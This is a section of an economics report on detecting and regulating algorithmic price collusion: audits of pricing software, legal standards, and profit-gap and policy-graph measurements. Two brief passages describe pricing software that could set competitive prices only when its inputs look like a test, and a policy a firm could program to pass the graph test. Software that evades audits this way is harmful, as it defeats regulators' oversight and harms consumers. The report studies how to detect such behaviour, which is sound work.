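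Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out several practical limits. With n firms, m prices and a memory of l periods, there are m^(n × l) histories to query. Two firms with 15 prices have 225 histories if they remember one period, but 11.4 million if they remember three. Real software probably uses a shorter summary of the past, since a table that large would be very hard to learn. The regulator could query a sample of histories instead, but might miss the reactions that make undercutting unprofitable. A snapshot of the software also leaves out whatever it learns later.

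The regulator must also confirm that the policy it queries is the one the firm uses. Hartline et al. and Chassang and Ortner both recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars' software kept emissions low during tests but not in normal use. Pricing software could likewise set competitive prices whenever its inputs looked like a test.

A regulator with the code and training data could estimate the meta-game gap by retraining the agents and substituting a different algorithm for one of them. It could also see which information the software uses. This may matter a great deal, because *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that, when firms change prices at different times, collusive outcomes depend strongly on what the algorithms condition their prices on.

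But reading code is expensive and could expose trade secrets, and it is hard to tell from a neural network's code how it will behave. Hartline notes that nothing in the source code of a Q-learning agent would show an intent to collude. The regulator would learn more by running the code, but would then have to simulate the customers, which again requires knowing demand and cost.

Chassang and Ortner propose a way to avoid much of this measurement. A seller would enclose its pricing software in a second program, a "pricing wrapper", which receives the recommended price and records past profits. The wrapper follows the recommendations when they perform well, but charges a different price when, based on past data, that price would have raised current profit. In the long run, the seller has almost no regret, whatever the original software was designed to do. The regulator never has to read or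 approve that software. Chassang and Ortner leave open how long this would take in a realistic market. A simple wrapper also considers only current profit, so it would override a hotel's sound decision to hold back rooms for later guests.

### Testing sellers one at a time

The audit tests each seller separately, so a pass clears only that seller. In the earlier example of a learner and a planner, the learner would pass, and the regulator would find high regret only if it also tested the planner. The regulator therefore needs a log from every important seller, including any that set prices by hand and have no probabilities to record.

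*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a regulator can test every seller's record separately and still miss coordination that is visible only when it compares sellers.

### What a failed test could mean in US law

A firm does not break US federal law merely by failing one of these tests. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal statute on collusion, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so it requires an agreement. Perkins Coie's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing* explains that tacit collusion alone is generally not actionable. Courts have not always required direct proof of an agreement. Chassang and Ortner describe a 1946 case in which the courts found the largest tobacco companies guilty on mostly circumstantial evidence, including years of nearly identical prices. In recent decades, though, successful cases have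 almost always involved evidence of communication.

A failed test might still help start a case. Plaintiffs often need a firm's internal documents to prove an agreement, but since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, they must show that an agreement is plausible before they can get them, and parallel prices alone are not enough. Chassang and Ortner think statistical evidence could meet this standard if it comes from a test that competitive firms are almost certain to pass. Hartline and colleagues' audit doesn't qualify in its present form, because a competitive seller also fails if its log is too short or it hasn't experimented enough. A court would at least need to see the estimated regret and the margin of error separately.

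Federal enforcement in late 2026 still concentrates on agreements and shared information. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the Justice Department applies long-standing Sherman Act principles to pricing software and tells companies to know what data go into their tools and where the outputs go. In the third quarter, the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software. The government alleges that landlords used the software to share confidential data. Cooley's *Navigating Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Software* (2026) describes a proposed settlement in the meat industry that prohibits reporting nonpublic price information to competing processors. The Q-learning agents in the standard duopoly reached high prices without exchanging such information.

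Several states have gone further, mostly in the same direction. Since January 2026, California has prohibited agreements to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm". Mondaq's *New laws regulating algorithmic pricing enacted in New York and California* defines this as software that two or more people use and that takes in competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* objects that the law covers only explicit collusion through shared tools, not firms that reach the same prices independently.

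However, a change in California's pleading standard could make a failed test more useful. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* reports that plaintiffs there only have to make a conspiracy plausible and no longer have to allege facts that exclude independent action.

Since December 2025, New York law has prohibited landlords from setting rents with algorithms that analyse information from several landlords, whether or not that information is public. But PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reports that a federal court has blocked part of the law on constitutional grounds. None of these laws makes a large gap or high regret an offence.

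A new law could take one of two forms. Under a per se rule, certain conduct is illegal whatever its effects, as price-fixing agreements are now. Under the rule of reason, a court examines the purpose and effects of the conduct in its market. Hartline and colleagues interpret a duty to pass their audit as a per se rule. They argue that a firm that wants to maximize profit has no reasonable need for an algorithm that doesn't optimize. They consider this rule better than San Francisco's outright ban on rent-setting algorithms, which also prohibits software that makes the market more competitive.

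But their own simulation shows why a per se rule would be hard to apply without a case-by-case inquiry. Deciding which costs are plausible requires investigating the seller and its market. Cartels pass the test if the range of plausible costs is too wide, and competitive firms can fail it if the range is too narrow to include the true cost. The inquiry would also have to consider limited stock, changing costs and other innocent reasons for regret. At present, a failed test seems a better reason to open such an inquiry than to impose a penalty.

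A regulator might also obtain better data by negotiating. Chassang and Ortner describe consent orders, in which a firm accepts restrictions on its conduct without admitting guilt. An order could require a firm to log its price probabilities or use a pricing wrapper. But firms accept such terms largely because they fear prosecution, and under current federal law a firm has less to fear if its software learned to set high prices on its own.

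## Which further measurements would tell the cases apart?

An auditor who can query the firms' software can measure the price, the one-period gap and the repeated-game gap. Combining them gives a better diagnosis than using one alone, because each fails to distinguish a different set of cases.

| Situation | Price | One-period gap | Repeated-game gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Nash price | zero | zero |
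| Collusion held up by punishment | above Nash | positive | zero |
| High prices left by poor learning | above Nash | positive | positive |
| Price war | below Nash | positive | zero or positive |

"Zero" means within the auditor's tolerance. The second and third rows differ only in the last column. A price war can have either value in that column, because the low prices may be a punishment that each firm does best by carrying out, or another result of poor learning.

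### Trying the table on known cases

Two firms that use grim trigger at the monopoly price fall in the second row of the table, as they should, because the price is 1.925, the one-period gap is 22% of profit and the repeated-game gap is zero. But after a single undercut, the same two rules fall in the first row permanently.

Most of the Q-learning pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained belong in the third row, because an agent's best deviation gained 17.5% on average. An auditor who tried only the one-period undercut would have put 92% of the pairs in the second row instead. Luo and colleagues also found no evidence of credible threats among their pretrained pairs of policies, so few agents of this type may belong in the second row.

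The table misclassifies a no-regret learner paired with a planner, a case with high prices and a large one-period gap. If the auditor lets the learner keep learning, neither firm can gain much by changing its algorithm, so the pair falls in the second row even though neither firm threatens the other. If the auditor freezes the learner at a price of 0.98, the planner could raise its profit from about 0.37 to 0.97 per period, so the pair moves to the third row even though both algorithms were close to optimal.

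Both answers are wrong because the table is based on the assumption that high prices come either from punishment or from a failure to optimise. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* attributes this assumption to much of the economic literature and constructs the learner and the planner as a counterexample.

The price leader from the earlier discussion of foresight is misclassified for a similar reason. Its rival is only charging the best reply to the leader's last price, but the leader's one-period gap of 7% and near-zero repeated-game gap look like collusion sustained by punishment.

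The table has no row for two agents that charge the Nash price but have a large repeated-game gap, which the earlier example of an accidental reaction showed is possible. An auditor who looked only at the last column would group them with the poor learners in the third row.

### Comparing the rival with a copy that doesn't react

The table gives a yes or no where the truth is often a matter of degree. A rival's reaction may remove most of the incentive to undercut without removing all of it. To measure this, the auditor can calculate firm 1's gap twice:

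1. Calculate what firm 1 could gain against firm 2's actual frozen policy.
2. Replace firm 2 with a copy that keeps charging its usual prices whatever firm 1 does, and calculate the gain again.
3. Subtract the first gain from the second.

A positive difference is the amount by which firm 2's reaction reduces the temptation to deviate. This comparison is original to this report and is built from the definition of the gap. The figures below are also original, calculated for the standard duopoly with δ = 0.95.

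| Firm 2's rule | Gain against the copy | Gain against the actual policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger at 1.925 | 22% | 0% | 22 points |
| Charges 1.662 once after an undercut, then returns to 1.925 regardless | 22% | 6.6% | 15 points |
| Always charges 1.925 | 22% | 22% | 0 points |
| Charges 1.775, but 1.925 whenever firm 1 has just charged 1.60 | 9.7% | 26% | −16 points |

Under grim trigger, firm 1 could earn 22% more in every period if firm 2 never reacted. But firm 2's threat of punishment makes any deviation unprofitable.

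The table of situations puts the second rule among the poor learners because a clever rival could still gain 6.6%, even though firm 2's reaction removes about 70% of the temptation. The last rule has a negative difference because the reaction rewards undercutting. The trained Q-learning pairs may be closer to this rule than to grim trigger, since their average gain is 17.5%, and a rival that kept its price fixed at their average would allow a gain of only about 10%.

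When prices are constant, the gain against the copy equals the one-period gap as a share of profit. The comparison therefore needs only the data in the last two columns of the first table, as long as both columns use the same unit. If the firms' prices cycle, the copy has to repeat the cycle.

Koulouris and Campajola make the same kind of comparison for a single deviation in their asset-selling game. G is the deviator's gain if its partner keeps to its usual trades, and H is the cost that the partner's reaction adds. The reaction deters the deviation if H is at least as large as G. The deviator goes back to its own learned policy whether or not the partner reacts, so its later trades may also change. Koulouris and Campajola measure that effect separately when they check whether the partner's change in behaviour was large enough to explain H.

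However, a comparison based on a single deviation can mislead. In most of the Q-learning pairs, the rival's reaction made the forced undercut unprofitable, but the best deviation was still profitable.

### Punishment or ordinary competition?

Competitors also respond to price cuts, so a positive difference doesn't show that a rival is punishing anyone. For the price leader, the difference is about 7 points even without punishment.

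Tran and Yu calculate that, in their pricing game, a firm's best price falls by 0.36 to 0.44 for each unit that its rival's price falls, if prices are between the Nash and monopoly levels. Because this response is ordinary, they don't treat a reaction alone as punishment. In their related trading experiments, they call a rival's response punishment only if it is statistically significant and the deviation is unprofitable.

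An auditor can account for ordinary competitive responses by using a copy that follows price cuts at the competitive rate. Suppose the copy charges 1.925 and lowers its price by 0.42 for each unit that firm 1 has cut. Firm 1 would do best to charge about 1.71, which would raise its discounted profit by 10%. Ordinary competition would thus remove about 12 points of the 22% temptation under grim trigger, and the extra severity of the punishment accounts for the remaining 10. For the price leader, the remainder is zero because the copy behaves just like the real rival.

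By this standard, the Q-learning agents overreact. After a forced price cut of roughly 0.17, the rival's price fell by 0.303 on average, well over the size of the cut. But the rival also cut its price after a forced price increase, so the strength of a reaction doesn't establish its purpose.

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, measure the reaction without using profits at all. They compare how often a firm charges each price after its rival has cooperated with how often it does so after the rival has undercut. The total variation distance between these two sets of probabilities is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have no price in common. They prove that punishment can support a collusive equilibrium only if this distance is at least

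(1 − δ) × L / R

where L is the discounted profit that the deviator loses through the punishment, and R is the difference between the highest and lowest profits possible in one period. For grim trigger at the monopoly price, (1 − δ) × L is 0.115 and R is about 0.336 with the usual 15 prices, so the distance must be at least 0.34. It is actually 1, because the firm switches completely from 1.925 to 1.473.

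A distance of zero rules out punishment, but a large distance doesn't establish it, because the measure ignores how far apart the two prices are. Even a firm that always answers an undercut by lowering its price from 1.925 to 1.90 has a distance of 1.

Sivachandran and Paleja also used the distance to change what agents learn. In the standard duopoly, they reduced a Q-learning agent's reward whenever its prices depended on whether its rival had undercut. They also fed the agents invented experiences in which undercutting went unpunished. With both changes, the profit index fell from 0.88 to 0.003. The penalty alone lowered the index only partly, and the invented experiences alone barely changed it. If only retaliation held prices up, we would expect the penalty alone to lower the index more. The result fits the view that these agents also fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable,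 but it concerns how agents learn and can't show why a particular trained pair sets high prices.

### A version for electricity markets

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, combine similar measurements in a more realistic market, where four power stations, each run by a deep-learning agent, bid to supply a network with seven locations. They trained the agents in 18 versions of the market and chose three for closer study. In all three, prices were above the benchmark and at least one station could have gained in the short run by changing its bid, so the first two columns of the table could not separate them.

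They then forced one station to bid whatever would maximise its current profit. In the two markets with low demand, competitors lowered their bids, the deviating station earned less, and bids later recovered. In the third market, with medium demand, competitors showed no clear response. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call the first two markets "collusion-consistent" and attribute the high prices in the third to structural market power, meaning that limited power-line capacity protected some stations from competition.

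The label for the third market is doubtful. A firm that fully exploits its market power has no one-period gap, but the stations in this market had unused opportunities to profit. Those missed profits, together with the lack of retaliation, look more like poor learning. The benchmark is also confusing because it assumes that every station bids its true cost. In the standard duopoly, the same benchmark would be a price of 1, and two firms competing at the Nash price would appear to be charging 47% too much.

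The first two markets are also less clear than they look. When Seredyński and Tsaousoglou retrained the agents with almost no memory and very little weight on future profit, the agents stopped retaliating, but their bids did not fall consistently. High prices in these markets evidently didn't need retaliation, even though the original agents had learned to retaliate. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou accept that the network limits also supported the prices.

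### The shape of a pricing rule

All the gap calculations require profit data. Eschenbaum and Meylahn ask whether an auditor could find signs of collusion in the pricing policies alone, without knowing demand, costs or even which prices are high.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn turn a frozen pair of policies into a graph. Each point in the graph is a state, such as the pair of prices charged last period. The prices that the two policies choose in a state determine the next state, so the auditor draws one arrow from each state to the next. Following the arrows from any point eventually leads to a state that repeats forever or to a cycle of states. Eschenbaum and Meylahn call this state or cycle an attractor. If there are several, they study the one in the largest connected part of the graph.

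Two measures of the graph performed best:

- **Maximum betweenness** is the largest number of states whose route to the attractor passes through one particular state outside it. A high value means that the routes share a bottleneck.
- **Attractor in-degree** is the number of states with an arrow straight into the attractor, averaged over its states if it is a cycle.

With three prices there are nine states. If both firms always charge the Nash price, all nine arrows lead to the Nash state, so the attractor's in-degree is 9. The maximum betweenness is 1, because each of the other states lies only on its own route. If the firms instead charge the monopoly price but answer any departure with one period at the Nash price, seven states lead to the Nash state, which leads to the monopoly state. Eight routes then include the Nash state, counting its own, so the maximum betweenness is 8. The attractor's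 in-degree is 2, because only the Nash state and the monopoly state lead directly to it.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn chose their measures using the 101 equilibria of this small game, then tested them on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents with 15 prices. They varied δ from 0.1 to 0.95 to obtain both competitive and collusive pairs. The correlation with the profit index was 0.67 for maximum betweenness, −0.67 for attractor in-degree, and 0.57 for the average number of steps to the attractor. The first two correlations were close to zero at a δ of 0.1, where few pairs priced high, and were 0.73 and −0.56 at a δ of 0.95.

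A correlation of 0.67 means that a straight line through the data accounts for about 45% of the variation in the index, but an auditor can't work out from it how many competitive pairs the measure would flag or how many collusive ones it would miss. The auditor would need a cutoff to calculate those error rates, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn don't offer one that applies across markets.

Results from matching agents from different training runs show that false alarms are likely. These pairs had an average profit index of only 0.14, yet the busiest bottleneck still lay on the routes of 89 out of 224 states on average. Among these pairs, maximum betweenness was almost uncorrelated with the index (0.06), while attractor in-degree still had a correlation of −0.46 with it.

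A bottleneck is also not always a punishment. Frick describes neural-network agents that respond to an undercut with one period of low prices, then match each other and raise their prices in small steps. In a graph of such a rule, nearly every route would pass through the state just before the attractor, but that state would be the last step of the recovery. The measures also don't show whether undercutting is profitable. The Q-learning pairs of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso returned to their usual prices from almost any starting point but still missed large gains, so a graph could look collusive in either the second or the third row of the table.

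These measures do not detect permanent punishment. Under grim trigger with three prices, the monopoly state leads only to itself and the other eight states lead directly to the Nash state. The largest part of the graph therefore has an in-degree of 8 and a maximum betweenness of 1, almost the same as under competition, so two firms could charge the monopoly price in every period and pass the test. Learned policies rarely take this form, but a firm that knew about the test could program one that does.

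Studying the attractor with the highest price instead doesn't solve the problem. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn tried this on the 101 equilibria, the correlation for maximum betweenness fell from 0.94 to about 0.02, because no route leads back to the high price under grim trigger. *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026) proposes scoring each attractor by its price and weighting the score by the share of states that lead to it. With 225 states, the monopoly price under grim trigger would get a weight of 1/225. An auditor would do better to check which attractor the firms are in.

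### What each measurement requires

| Measurement | Demand and cost | Frozen policies | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price level | Yes, to calculate the Nash price | No | Current prices |
| One-period gap | Yes | No | Current prices |
| Repeated-game gap | Yes | Yes | The starting state |
| Comparison with a non-reacting copy | Yes | Yes | The rival's usual prices |
| Distance between responses | No | Yes, or a record with enough undercuts | A definition of an undercut |
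| Betweenness and in-degree | No | Yes, from all firms | A full list of states |
| Graph with scored prices | Yes, to calculate the Nash and monopoly prices | Yes, from all firms | A full list of states |

The first four measurements use the same estimates of demand and cost, so one error can distort them all in the same direction. If the auditor assumes a unit cost of 1.53 for the two firms using grim trigger at 1.925, every column of the first table points to competition, but this agreement shouldn't make the auditor more confident. The distance between responses doesn't depend on cost, so it would still be 1, and the auditor could still see that each firm's price depends on what the other has just done.
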